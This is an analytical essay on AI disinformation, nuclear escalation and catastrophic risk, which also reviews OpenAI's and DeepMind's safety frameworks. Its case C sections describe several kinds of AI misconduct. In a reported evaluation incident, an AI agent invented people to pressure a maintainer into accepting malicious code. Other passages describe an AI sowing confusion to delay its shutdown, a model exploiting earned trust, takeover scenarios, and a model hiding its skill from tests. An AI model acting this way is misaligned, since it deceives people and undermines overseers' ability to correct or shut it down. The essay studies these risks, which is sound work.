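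The cyberattack triggers this collapse. Disinformation is a risk factor that makes the collapse worse by weakening society beforehand and obstructing the repair. The decisive path is simpler because one extremely powerful system disrupts every important part of society, and nothing is strong enough to stop it.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity or its prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and that COVID-19 showed how quickly a local crisis can become global. This is good evidence that a collapse could spread, but not that it would be permanent. Most economies recovered from the pandemic, and connections between countries let less damaged regions send food, equipment and experts to those hit harder. Her argument therefore supports an accumulative existential catastrophe less well than a non-existential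 one, which she also allows for.

Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting causes. Kasirzadeh answers that the real world is complex too, and proposes monitoring for early signs that a society is approaching a threshold. She acknowledges that researchers still need to model these feedback effects and test the models against historical data. Without such models, nobody can say whether a threshold exists or how close a society is to it.

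### The polycrisis model

Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, reaches a similar conclusion but puts less emphasis on a single final trigger. In his model, AI will cause several different harms, these harms will interact and do much more damage together than they would separately, and the result will cause or amount to an existential catastrophe.

Suppose a pandemic would kill 100,000 people in a country that trusts its health officials, and medical disinformation would kill 2,000 people in a year without a pandemic. If neither affected the other, the two together would kill 102,000. But if the disinformation also persuades many people to refuse a pandemic vaccine, the total might be 180,000. The interaction would then account for 78,000 deaths, far more than disinformation causes alone.

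Bales focuses on harms that reduce a society's general ability to solve problems, since these make every other harm worse. He describes four ways this could happen:

- Unemployment and inequality cause unrest.
- Repeated emergencies exhaust governments and emergency services.
- Wealthy people protect themselves from the damage and lose interest in repairing it.
- Disinformation and rapid change leave people unable to agree on what is happening.

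From there he sees three possible routes to existential catastrophe. A small group could gain permanent, extreme power, helped by disinformation that keeps other institutions from organising against it. People could hand over so many decisions to competing AI systems that nobody controls society's direction any more. Or an AI system could seize power more easily because a society in disarray would be slow to recognise the danger and agree on a response. In this last route, disinformation could contribute to loss of control even if the AI system itself never spreads any.

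Bales considers the model "sufficiently plausible to call for further evaluation", but does not argue that such a catastrophe is likely or even that the risk already calls for action. He compares his work to NASA's study of how a space mission might fail, which does not require proof that it will. The model does not depend on every harm he lists. He notes that disinformation campaigns have plausibly had little effect on elections so far, but even if that remains true, the other harms might still produce a polycrisis. Bales explains how disinformation could contribute to a catastrophe, but does not show that it would be an essential cause.

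### A forged message in a military crisis

Case B is a faster danger that does not require a long social decline. Herb Lin, a security analyst, discusses it in *AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. *Disinformation as a multiplier of existential threat* (Drollette, 2026) summarises Lin's three hypothetical scenarios, in which AI distorts leaders' perceptions, contaminates intelligence and confuses the signals nuclear powers send one another.

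In case B, the escalation might begin with a recording in which the leader of country X seems to order an attack on country Y. X's own forces ignore it, because real orders reach them through authenticated channels. Y's officials cannot know what X's leader said in private, so they put their forces on alert as a precaution. X's officials know their leader gave no such order, so they interpret Y's alert as preparation for a surprise attack. They put their own forces on alert, which seems to confirm the recording. Each side now has a real reason to fear the other, and exposing the forgery may not calm them.

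Several checks could interrupt this sequence. Y can use satellites and radar to see whether X is preparing to attack. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), leaders have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to verify an incoming nuclear strike and decide how to respond, and new manoeuvrable missiles could cut this to under ten. Those limits apply once sensors seem to detect a launch. If Y has only a recording, its officials may have hours to investigate.

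A forgery would be more dangerous if it coincided with a false alarm. *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (Dumbacher, 2025) recalls that a Soviet warning system wrongly reported an American nuclear attack in 1983. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false, partly because the system showed only a few missiles. If a convincing fake recording of the American president ordering an attack had appeared that night, Petrov might have taken it for independent confirmation.

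Officials in Y can also use a hotline to ask their counterparts in X what X intends, which satellites cannot show. But X would deny planning an attack whether or not it was planning one.

Human control of nuclear weapons is an incomplete safeguard. In 2024, Joe Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. This guards against a machine launching them by mistake, but the forger in case B is trying to deceive the human. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* adds that AI elsewhere in the military could give leaders false confidence in the information they receive. Leaders can also fall for fakes. AI Frontiers reports that American and Pakistani leaders have reacted to AI-generated images and spread them online.

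### Fabricated media in recent conflicts

Governments can also use disinformation to make nuclear threats. In October 2022, Russia alleged that Ukraine planned to detonate a "dirty bomb", a conventional explosive that scatters radioactive material. In an article summarised by Drollette, Polina Sinovets argues that Vladimir Putin used deepfakes and other disinformation to support the claim and to justify in advance a possible Russian nuclear strike. She says he wanted to intimidate Ukraine and its allies while 20,000 to 30,000 Russian troops withdrew from southern Kherson. The campaign could be dangerous even if it fooled no foreign leader, because the false story served as a threat and a possible pretext for a strike.

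The conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025 is a fuller example of fabricated media in a clash between two nuclear powers. After gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir, India launched missile strikes on Pakistan on 7 May, and Pakistan retaliated. The fighting lasted four days.

False reports spread on both sides. Khan, Raj and Khan (2025), in *Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War*, found that the most common form was old or unrelated footage, such as video of Gaza presented as Indian strikes. Users also passed off video game footage as combat. One AI-generated image of a ruined stadium in Rawalpindi received 9.6 million views on X. Only 73 of the 437 posts in the study carried a Community Note, X's label for added context.

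One of the AI fakes showed Pakistan's military spokesman, General Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, admitting the loss of two fighter jets. Nighat Dad, founder of the Digital Rights Foundation in Pakistan, said in an RNZ report (2025) that the lip movements were nearly perfect and that only the Urdu dialect and some mispronounced words gave it away. The video reached prime-time television debates before fact-checkers exposed it. ISD's *Missiles and misinformation* also describes the apparent hacking of a Pakistani government account. That incident is closer to case B, because a false message from a real official account is harder to dismiss than one from a stranger.

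Some of this demand for falsehood was deliberate. One Indian account with more than 460,000 followers urged people to spread any news that damaged Pakistan, whether true or false. Major Indian broadcasters repeated false claims that India had attacked Karachi's port, and the Indian navy later said it had not. Pakistan's government lifted a months-long ban on X, which Indian and Pakistani media linked to the information campaign. Journalists and officials who might have corrected falsehoods sometimes helped spread them, which weakens the argument from adaptation. But most of the material needed no AI, which supports Simon and colleagues' doubts about how much the technology changes.

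Khan and colleagues conclude that online disinformation contributed to real-world escalation. Their evidence consists mainly of posts, broadcasts and view counts, so it shows how widely the falsehoods spread, but not whether any commander acted on them. Many would also have been unlikely to deceive a government, since Pakistan's navy, for example, could check whether Karachi's port was burning. Claims about the other side's intentions are harder to check. Full Fact's *Video of Donald Trump talking about India and Pakistan is a deepfake* (2025) describes a potentially more dangerous fake, in which Trump appeared to say that India had broken the ceasefire with a drone attack on Pakistani civilians. The video had more than 344,000 views on Facebook.

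Public anger over false reports could affect decisions even when officials know the truth. A government may find it harder to accept a ceasefire if its citizens falsely believe that they are winning or that the enemy has just bombed a major city. South Asian Voices warns of this pressure, and India's home ministry issued an advisory about sensational television coverage.

According to BASIC's *Unpacking the May 2025 India–Pakistan Crisis* (2026), India and Pakistan agreed a ceasefire over their military hotline on 10 May, after diplomacy that involved the United States. Experts still disagree about how great the danger was. Matt Korda of SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms and conflict, judged that strikes on nuclear-related military sites, combined with disinformation from third parties, could have turned the conflict into a nuclear crisis. A year later, RNA Media reported SIPRI's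 assessment that both governments had taken deliberate steps to avoid nuclear escalation. The two judgements are compatible, since leaders can act carefully in a situation that disinformation has made more dangerous.

### How likely is a chain of plausible steps?

Each step on either route may sound reasonable, but the whole sequence can still be unlikely. Suppose someone gives each of the first three steps in the risk-factor argument a 70% chance, assuming that the earlier ones have happened. The chance that all three happen is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%.

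The last step makes the number much smaller. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe this century is 4% if societies stay healthy and 5% if disinformation has weakened them. Disinformation then contributes only the extra percentage point, so the added risk is 0.343 × 0.01 = 0.00343, or about one chance in 290.

These numbers are invented, and the result depends most on the one that researchers know least about. If disinformation raised the risk from 4% to 4.01% instead, its contribution would fall to about one in 29,000. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that even a small reduction in existential risk is extremely valuable because so much is at stake. One chance in 290 would justify serious effort. But the same reasoning could justify work on almost any imaginable danger, so it cannot show that disinformation deserves more effort than, say, better vaccines.

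Repetition matters more on the fast route. If a forged message had a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a war in each crisis, the risk over 20 similar crises would be about 2%. The peaceful end of one crisis in May 2025 is not enough to confirm or refute the per-crisis estimate, because peace would have been likely even if the chance had been 1 in 10.

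## When the AI system is the manipulator

In case C, an AI system persuades officials to leave it running, in pursuit of an aim that its developers never intended. Unlike the forged message in case B, this persuasion has no person behind it who wants to deceive. The system may use the same skill as the propagandist's model in case A, and this shared skill is the main reason to think that disinformation and loss of control are one problem.

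### Capability, propensity and principal

A persuasive system's capability, propensity and principal can vary separately. Its capability is how well it can persuade. Its propensity is how readily it tries, with or without instructions. Its principal, a term from law and economics, is whoever it acts for.

Cases A and C could involve the same capability, and even the same model, but they need different propensities. The state in case A needs a model that obeys when told to write propaganda. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* introduces a test of this willingness, which measures whether a model tries to persuade, regardless of whether it succeeds. When the researchers asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to persuade a user to join ISIS, it produced empathic and coercive arguments.

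Case C requires a model that manipulates people without being asked to, which is different from producing propaganda on request. One tendency can even rule out the other. A perfectly obedient model would be ideal for the propagandist but harmless in case C, because it would shut down as soon as the officials told it to. A model that refused every request for propaganda might still flatter the officials deciding its future.

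The principals differ too. A foreign government has diplomats, bank accounts and something to lose, so other governments can threaten it with sanctions, whereas in case C there is nobody to threaten.

A real example of unrequested manipulation occurred in July 2026, while the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was measuring how well seven models could solve a cybersecurity challenge. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the 122 runs took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's human maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused.

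This was a small influence operation with a single target and no human propagandist. The agent's capability fell short, but it clearly had a propensity to deceive, since nobody had told it to. Its principal is harder to identify, because it used unauthorised means to pursue its operators' goal, which was to complete the task AISI had set. The system in case C differs in that it has a goal of its own.

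AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safety filters. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible by legitimate means. AISI cannot yet say how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. The ten runs were also not independent, because later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. The incident shows that such behaviour can arise without a request, but it is a poor basis for estimating how often that happens.

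### A contested shutdown

*'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano used this incident as an example in his Hinton Lectures on AI takeover, given in Toronto in November 2026. Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, and once led OpenAI's work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him defining takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing their own goals "call the shots" and a person who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano put the chance of this within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that the risk for the next year alone was nearer 10% than 1% (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). These are one expert's judgements,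 and he stressed in the lectures that the size of the risk is hard to state.

The second lecture dealt with what might happen when a government tries to regain control. Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* that Christiano thinks a hostile system could recruit human allies or set people with conflicting goals against each other. Christiano also thinks it could create confusion about what was happening, so that a person on the street could not tell whether AI had caused the problem or whether a government or a technology company was abusing AI.

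An AI system could delay its own shutdown without persuading the public of anything in particular. For example, a government might order a company to switch off the data centres that run the system. Within an hour, the system could spread claims that it has seized control, that the minister wants it for himself, and that the company has staged an emergency to escape its debts. Any of these might be true, and each could find believers. The engineers who would have to cut the power might then wait for a lawyer's opinion, delaying the shutdown by a day.

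In this scenario, the AI system uses the methods of case A to pursue the aim of case C. The small effects found in experiments on covert persuasion offer limited reassurance, because those experiments measured whether people moved towards one chosen opinion, and here it is enough to leave people uncertain. But public confusion matters only if shutting the system down depends on the public, the courts or a reluctant company. If a few technicians have clear authority to cut the power, the confusion comes too late to stop them.

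The same confusion could also help a government. Ministers who faced genuine protests could blame a rogue AI for them and claim emergency powers. Citizens would need reliable information about who had ordered what, whether or not the AI was really to blame.

### Super-persuasion

The danger of case C depends partly on how persuasive AI can become. Super-persuasion is the ability to change minds far more effectively than the best human persuaders. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper about a future in which AI greatly speeds up research, describes how this might give anyone the equivalent of an army of the most skilled lawyers, lobbyists and marketers, ready to argue for even the wildest falsehood.

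The AI researcher Beth Barnes had earlier proposed a testable standard for the strongest form of persuasion she considers in *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021). A person is warned that an AI character may lie and show them fake evidence, then talks to it for as long as they like. The AI meets the standard if there is a 50% chance that the person then trusts it above all other sources for the next few days.

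Barnes also described two weaker forms. After some months, a companion bot would influence someone's opinions about as much as a charismatic and opinionated partner. An assistant bot would be so reliable on everyday matters that people would also turn to it on questions they could not check and let it filter their news. She gave the strongest form a 15% chance of becoming possible at least a year before AI could make strategic plans over long periods, and gave each weaker form a 30% chance. She called these numbers "very made-up".

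One reason to expect super-persuasion is that persuasion is easy to train. A developer can pay people to talk to a model and then ask whether they changed their minds. Barnes calculated that $100 million would buy 30 million ten-minute conversations at $20 an hour. Developers also have a financial incentive, since companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on digital advertising.

Another reason is that AI has unlimited time for each person. Canvassers and advertisements reach people briefly, while friends and partners can influence them for years. Barnes adds that an AI would only need to win enough trust that the person came back before the effect wore off, without having to convert anyone permanently. The fading seen in experiments is therefore less of an obstacle for an assistant that people use every day than for a campaign that reaches them once.

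The main reason for doubt is that humans have always lived among others who wanted to manipulate them, so natural selection should have removed easy ways of doing it. Deliberate searches for such methods have also had disappointing results. Barnes mentions MKUltra, the CIA's secret programme of mind-control experiments, although she suspects it was badly run. Political loyalties are stable too, with only about 5% of Americans switching between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017.

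*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that as AI improves, people could also grow stubborn and distrust all arguments, including good ones. This would protect them from manipulation, but it would also lead them to ignore accurate warnings. The paper says AI's overall effect on human reasoning will probably be positive, partly because AI can correct errors as well as spread them. In one experiment it cites, short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted a couple of months.

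Since Barnes wrote, AI has out-persuaded elite debaters in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, but its advantage seemed to come from writing more and faster rather than from a hidden weakness in the human mind. Barnes's standard also requires that people come to trust the AI above every other source, which the experiments did not test.

An AI adviser may not need extraordinary skill to manipulate someone, however. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a forum post from 2026, rejects the usual picture of persuasion as a salesman winning over a sceptic. Its example is a politician whose AI has given her months of surprising but correct advice. She once ignored its warning about an infrastructure bill, and her state paid $40 million for emergency repairs. Now the AI tells her that a long-serving human adviser is secretly undermining her.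 Her chief of staff and a think tank seem to confirm this, but both relied on the same AI. She has no special reason to doubt the claim, since so many of the AI's earlier claims proved true.

In this example, the danger comes from the AI's position more than its eloquence. The AI has earned the politician's trust on questions she could check, then exploits it on one she cannot. It also controls much of her other evidence. The argument assumes that the system is already trying to deceive her and that its copies work together, so it gives little indication of how likely the situation is. It does suggest that in case C, the officials deciding on a shutdown should have some advice that does not come through the system in question. A rival AI might provide it, though according to the post, the two systems might collude, or people might stop listening to both.

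### Whoever controls the assistant

The politician's false advice could have come from a system with aims of its own, or from one that someone had secretly trained to serve a foreign power. A small group that controls an assistant used by millions of people, and quietly shapes what they believe, would fall between cases A and C. Humans direct the assistant, as in case A, but its users think it is working for them, as the officials do in case C.

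The philosophical article *Sophistry on steroids?* (2025) treats as the central worry about persuasive AI that a few powerful actors might dominate the "marketplace of arguments", the stock of reasons people draw on when discussing public questions. The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes a similar warning from Hackenburg and colleagues about "a consolidation of influence among already-powerful actors". The researchers also say that cheap persuasion could have the opposite effect by helping small charities, grassroots activists and people who represent themselves in court.

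Whether to call this misuse, disinformation or concentration of power depends on what one wants to describe:

- **Misuse** describes what someone did. The label fits if the owners deliberately use the assistant to harm its users, but not if they sincerely believe that they are correcting a bias.
- **Disinformation** describes the content. It fits if the assistant gives false or misleading answers in order to deceive. An assistant that openly argued for its owners' views with accurate facts would not qualify, however many people it won over.
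- **Concentration of power** describes the result. It can come about without any lie, for example if most people in a country take their political information from one company's product.

Grey and Segerie class concentration of power as a systemic risk, meaning harm that arises as AI becomes part of society, and put disinformation campaigns in a different category. They accept that such categories overlap. In this case all three labels could apply at once, and each suggests a different response. A court could punish the owners for deceiving customers, but the next owners would have the same power.

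The eight-week experiment on covert persuasion suggests that hidden influence is weak on a single policy, but it did not test an assistant that filters all of someone's news for years. Persuasion is only one route to power. In the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, Tom Davidson discusses it alongside cyberattacks and autonomous military robots. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that even dictators have needed human supporters, who could desert them, and that loyal automated armies would remove this check. A group with such an army would have much less need to persuade anyone.

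### Does a shared ability make a shared problem?

AI-enabled disinformation and catastrophic AI risk could share persuasion as a mechanism and still mostly need different remedies. In the same way, arson and faulty wiring both burn down houses, and sprinklers help against both, but police catch arsonists and electricians repair wiring.

Anna Gausen gives a reason to treat the mechanism as important in its own right. In her talk *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, she calls influence over people "foundational" to other threats, including loss of control, because many of them depend at some point on the AI getting a person to do something. If so, measuring persuasion helps researchers assess both problems.

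But the measurements may not apply here, since a system might need to persuade very few people, and only slightly. Suppose five officials decide by majority and three of them favour a shutdown. If the system has a one in ten chance of changing the mind of each of those three, the chance that it wins over at least one and blocks the shutdown is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. An ability that would have little effect on an election could therefore decide case C. The officials might also have their own reasons to wait, such as the cost of switching off a profitable product.

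Repetition makes case B more dangerous, but here it helps the officials. If they met every week for four weeks and considered the question afresh each time, the system would have to win all four votes, and its chance of doing so would be 0.271⁴, or about one in 185. Real officials would remember last week's arguments, so the true chance would be higher, but regular reviews still help as long as a shutdown remains possible.

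Other abilities may matter more than persuasion. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists "super-strategy" separately from persuasion, meaning skill at exploiting loopholes, playing rivals off against each other and arranging events so that people choose what suits the strategist. Patel (2023), in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, summarises a takeover scenario that relies on threats, control of physical infrastructure and offers of technology to countries that cooperate. Christiano's main scenario is similar. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, describes AI agents first gaining control of the company that built them, then of internet-based infrastructure, and finally overthrowing the government. Threats and offers are communication, but they can work without deceiving anyone, so fact-checking would not protect against them.

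Barnes agreed that manipulation would be "just one tool" for a system capable of superhuman planning. She thought persuasion might matter most in the years before such systems existed, because a conversation takes much less planning than a takeover. That period could be short. Christiano told Patel that there was perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year on the current path. On slower forecasts, AI systems would need people's permission and help for longer, and persuasion would remain important.

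The remaining objection is that lessons in spotting fake news would not tell the officials in case C whether the system's warning was honest. They need a system that does not try to manipulate them, which is a matter of alignment. Barnes largely accepts this. She estimated that persuasion as a separate threat was perhaps a tenth as large as the threat from alignment failure, and thought that protection against manipulative systems would very probably require progress in alignment. Part of her reason was that developers could create manipulative systems by accident. For example, a model trained on customers' ratings may learn to tell people what they want to hear.

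Aligning a system with its operator's wishes would not solve case A, though, and could make it worse by giving the propagandist a more dependable tool. The same is true of a company that secretly slants its assistant. A stricter aim would help in all these cases: the system should be honest with everyone it talks to. Barnes recommends training models for truthfulness instead of particular values, but warns that even this could build the designers' own biases into what counts as true. An honesty requirement would also protect people only from systems whose developers had adopted it, and a government planning a disinformation campaign could run its own model.

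## Whether persuasion meets developers' tests for a severe risk

A developer that trains its models to be honest still has to decide what to do if one proves dangerously persuasive. Leading AI companies have written safety frameworks that name the dangers they test for and the results that would make them hold a model back. OpenAI included persuasion in its framework in 2023 and removed it in April 2025. Google DeepMind added manipulation to its framework five months later. The companies disagree more about what makes a risk severe than about how well AI persuades.

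### OpenAI's persuasion scale

OpenAI adopted the first version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023 (OpenAI, 2023). Under it, OpenAI tracked four categories of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy (including a model's ability to copy or improve itself). A model could score low, medium, high or critical in each. OpenAI would release a model only if it scored medium or lower in every category with safeguards in place, and would stop developing one that still scored critical in any. A high score for persuasion could therefore block a release even if the model scored low in the other three categories.

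Strong persuasion is rare because it takes people a lot of work. OpenAI was concerned that a model can produce persuasive content, up to the limit of its ability, at almost no cost. OpenAI's scale therefore compared models with human persuaders.

| Level | What the model's persuasion can match | OpenAI's reason for concern |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article | Negligible, since such articles are already common |
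| Medium | A typical opinion piece, or a conversation with a randomly chosen person | Like hiring a large, cheap and moderately skilled workforce |
| High | A "country-wide change agent" | Could dramatically affect elections |
| Critical | No human comparison | Could help someone control states or extract secrets |

A critical model would be able to make nearly everyone "take action on a belief that goes against their natural interest".

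OpenAI rated GPT-4o, its main model of 2024, borderline medium risk for persuasion and low risk in every other category. A model's overall rating was its highest category rating, so GPT-4o was rated medium risk overall because of persuasion alone.

Newer models would probably score above medium, since AI out-persuaded even champion debaters in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. It is harder to say whether any model would score high, because no experiment has compared a model with a "country-wide change agent", and OpenAI's definition includes no criteria for recognising one. Influence over a whole country is also much harder to measure than the persuasive skill tested in experiments. A national leader's influence comes partly from office, fame and a party organisation, which a chatbot lacks however well it argues.

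### The removal in April 2025

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) does not include persuasion in either of its two lists of categories. The Tracked Categories are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI tests its frontier models for these before release and requires safeguards when a model crosses a threshold. The Research Categories are dangers that OpenAI is still learning to measure, or abilities that could weaken its other safeguards. They include nuclear weapons and sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test.

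A capability belongs among the Tracked Categories if it creates a risk that meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** It is possible to identify a causal path by which frontier AI leads to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** Tests of the capability closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** The harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.
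- **Net new:** Without frontier AI, the same kind of culprit could not achieve the same result at the same scale and cost, using tools available in, say, 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** People feel the harm as soon as it happens, or there is no feasible way to repair it.

OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", but did not say which criteria they failed to meet. It argued that many of these risks need solutions from society as a whole, and mentioned its support for provenance standards and state laws. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would instead rely on its Model Spec (which sets out how its models should behave), limits on the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse, including influence operations.

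In 2023, OpenAI's persuasion category included tests of deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving access or information). In 2025, it listed deception under a Research Category called Undermining Safeguards, and social engineering under another called Long-range Autonomy. OpenAI therefore kept studying some of the skills that a system might use against its overseers, as in case C, but removed the part of the old category that dealt with public opinion, as in case A.

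OpenAI's actions in 2026 showed what a company may do when a model approaches a threshold in a tracked category. In August, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might be critically dangerous in cybersecurity. Another unreleased OpenAI model had already broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of one type of training on hold. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had crossed the critical threshold and needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI could choose to delay a model for being too persuasive, but no threshold in its framework would require it to.

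### The critics

Experts interviewed for Fortune in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) disagreed about the removal. Shyam Krishna, who leads research on AI policy at RAND Europe, described it as more a change of approach than a mistake. He thought OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or for its own usage rules. He added that it remained to be seen how this would work in politics, because AI's persuasive power there was "still a contested issue".

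Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that offers tools against AI-manipulated content, called the decision a mistake at a time when language models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at Brookings and other institutions, said OpenAI had ignored context, since persuasion could be especially dangerous for children or people in authoritarian states. A safety researcher outside OpenAI, who asked to remain anonymous, defended the company. He found persuasion more ambiguous than help with a weapon and harder to test before release, so he thought terms of service were a reasonable way to deal with it.

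Radsch is concerned with who gets hurt, and a threshold of thousands of deaths is a poor way to protect a vulnerable individual. But OpenAI never meant its framework to cover every harm. It set a high bar so that the worst dangers would get attention in proportion to their size, and it has other safety work for lesser ones. A critic of OpenAI's decision to remove persuasion therefore needs to show that persuasion could cause harm on the scale of the dangers still in the framework.

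In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued that the only technical ground he could find for excluding persuasion was the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable, which he traced to Meta's earlier framework. He accepted the purpose of the requirement, since people can deal with some harms after they begin. But he considered persuasion a special case, because people whom an AI has won over may not want to undo what it did.

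Mowshowitz also thought that society had no defence against a model at the old critical level. Such a model could presumably convince the people testing it that it was not dangerously persuasive. He objected to the timing too, because a preparedness framework is supposed to track a danger well before it becomes serious.

Current evidence only partly supports his argument. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, most of the AI's effect on opinion had faded after five to ten months, so today's models do not seem to lock people into new beliefs. But people can take irreversible steps while the effect lasts. A voter who regrets a choice in March cannot take back a ballot cast the previous November, and officials who change their minds a week later may no longer be able to shut a system down.

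### Five criteria, three cases

OpenAI applied its criteria to persuasion in general. Applying them to each of the three cases gives a more precise result. Persuasion would qualify if even one case met all five criteria, because a capability has to create only one qualifying risk.

| Criterion | Case A: election propaganda | Case B: forged order in a crisis | Case C: AI talks officials out of a shutdown |
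|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Weakly | Yes | Yes |
| Measurable | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Severe | Only indirectly | Yes | Yes, if the system then causes a catastrophe |
| Net new | Partly | For a lone forger, not for a state | Yes |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Usually not | Yes | Yes, if the delay makes a shutdown impossible |

**Case A** meets developers' tests least well. Propaganda doesn't kill anyone directly, so it could cause deaths only by swinging a close election whose winner then did something such as starting a war. Researchers can measure how far a message shifts opinion, but the effect on an election depends mostly on how many people the campaign reaches, which can't be measured by testing the model.

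States also ran fake accounts before 2021, and human-written covert propaganda was about as persuasive as the AI-written kind in the experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite. AI now makes it possible to hold thousands of skilled conversations at once for very little money. This could satisfy the "net new" test, which takes scale and cost into account. But the campaign lasts for months, opponents can answer it, and voters can usually remove the winner at the next election.

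**Case B** easily meets the tests for severity and speed. A war between nuclear powers would kill far more than a few thousand people, and no correction could undo those deaths. The causal path is the chain of alerts and counter-alerts described earlier.

Its weakness is that frontier AI may add little. A state with a good impressionist or the deepfake software of 2021 could have attempted the same forgery. A lone forger probably could not, and OpenAI's criterion allows for this difference because it is based on what the same culprit could have done. But a forger today may need only a specialised voice-cloning tool, which a framework for the most capable general-purpose models does not cover. The risk is also hard to measure, because a developer can test how often listeners mistake a cloned voice for a real one, but not whether officers under pressure would act on the forgery before using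 the hotline.

**Case C** comes closest to meeting all five criteria. Persuasion delays a shutdown, and the delay allows whatever the system does next. Nothing like this was possible without advanced AI. The severity depends on the system, since leaving a harmless one running for another week hurts nobody.

Measurement is again the main obstacle. Persuading one official could be enough to prevent a shutdown, so a test would have to detect small effects on a few experienced people. Volunteers playing officials also know that their decisions have no real consequences. And a system trying to avoid shutdown would have a reason to hide its skill.

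None of the cases clearly meets every criterion, so OpenAI had a defensible reason to remove persuasion from its Tracked Categories. Its reason for leaving persuasion out of the Research Categories is much weaker. OpenAI created that list for capabilities that need more study before anyone can measure them rigorously, and for capabilities that could undermine its safeguards without doing direct harm. Persuasion in case C fits both descriptions. OpenAI lists deception under Undermining Safeguards, which covers some of this persuasion, but not a system that keeps itself running by choosing which facts to tell.

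### What deaths and dollars leave out

Whether case A counts as a severe risk depends heavily on the definition of severe harm. A covert foreign campaign could help a party win power in a country of 20 million people. The new government might then cancel all future elections but kill nobody, while the economy kept growing. By OpenAI's definition the harm would be zero, although 20 million people would have lost the ability to choose their government. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI said it worried about highly persuasive models because they could damage elections and democracy.

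If lost self-government counted as a severe harm, it could also count as irremediable. An election result can normally be reversed at the next election, but in this example there isn't one. Case A would then meet two more criteria, but only for campaigns that help to end democracy. The problems with measurement and novelty would remain, so even under this broader definition, the case for studying the risk would be stronger than the case for setting a threshold now.

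The economic part of the definition raises a different problem, which is whether to count indirect losses. Suppose a propaganda campaign changes an election result in a country with a GDP of $3 trillion, and the winner's policies reduce output by 1% for ten years. The loss is $30 billion a year, or $300 billion in total, which is large enough to count as severe. But an honest speech that changed the same result would have done the same economic damage. Counting indirect losses would therefore make the test cover nearly all effective political communication, while excluding them would mean it covers almost no propaganda.

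Developers have good reasons to count only deaths and financial losses. Both are fairly easy to measure, and people with opposite politics can agree on the totals. Few people would trust a company to make the political decision of which election results amount to a loss of self-government. A narrower rule could avoid some of this difficulty by covering any secret use of the model to deceive a large part of the electorate, regardless of who won. But the developer would still need to decide what share of the electorate counts as large.

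### Google DeepMind's opposite choice

In September 2025, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework as a new Critical Capability Level, the company's term for an ability that could create a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards (Flynn, King and Dragan, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, 2025). In version 3.1 of the framework, published on 17 April 2026, Google keeps the level but still calls it "exploratory" and expects that it may change substantially.

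According to Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". The change must happen during people's interactions with the model, and it must be reasonable to expect additional harm "at severe scale" as a result, compared with a world without generative AI. Google does not define "severe scale" by a number of deaths or dollars, so damage to democracy could count, but the threshold is less definite.

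Read literally, the wording covers a chatbot that changes voters' minds by talking with them, if the harm is large enough. It does not cover case B, because the officers hear a recording and never interact with the model that made it. It may also exclude most readers in case A, who see posts from fake accounts but do not reply to them.

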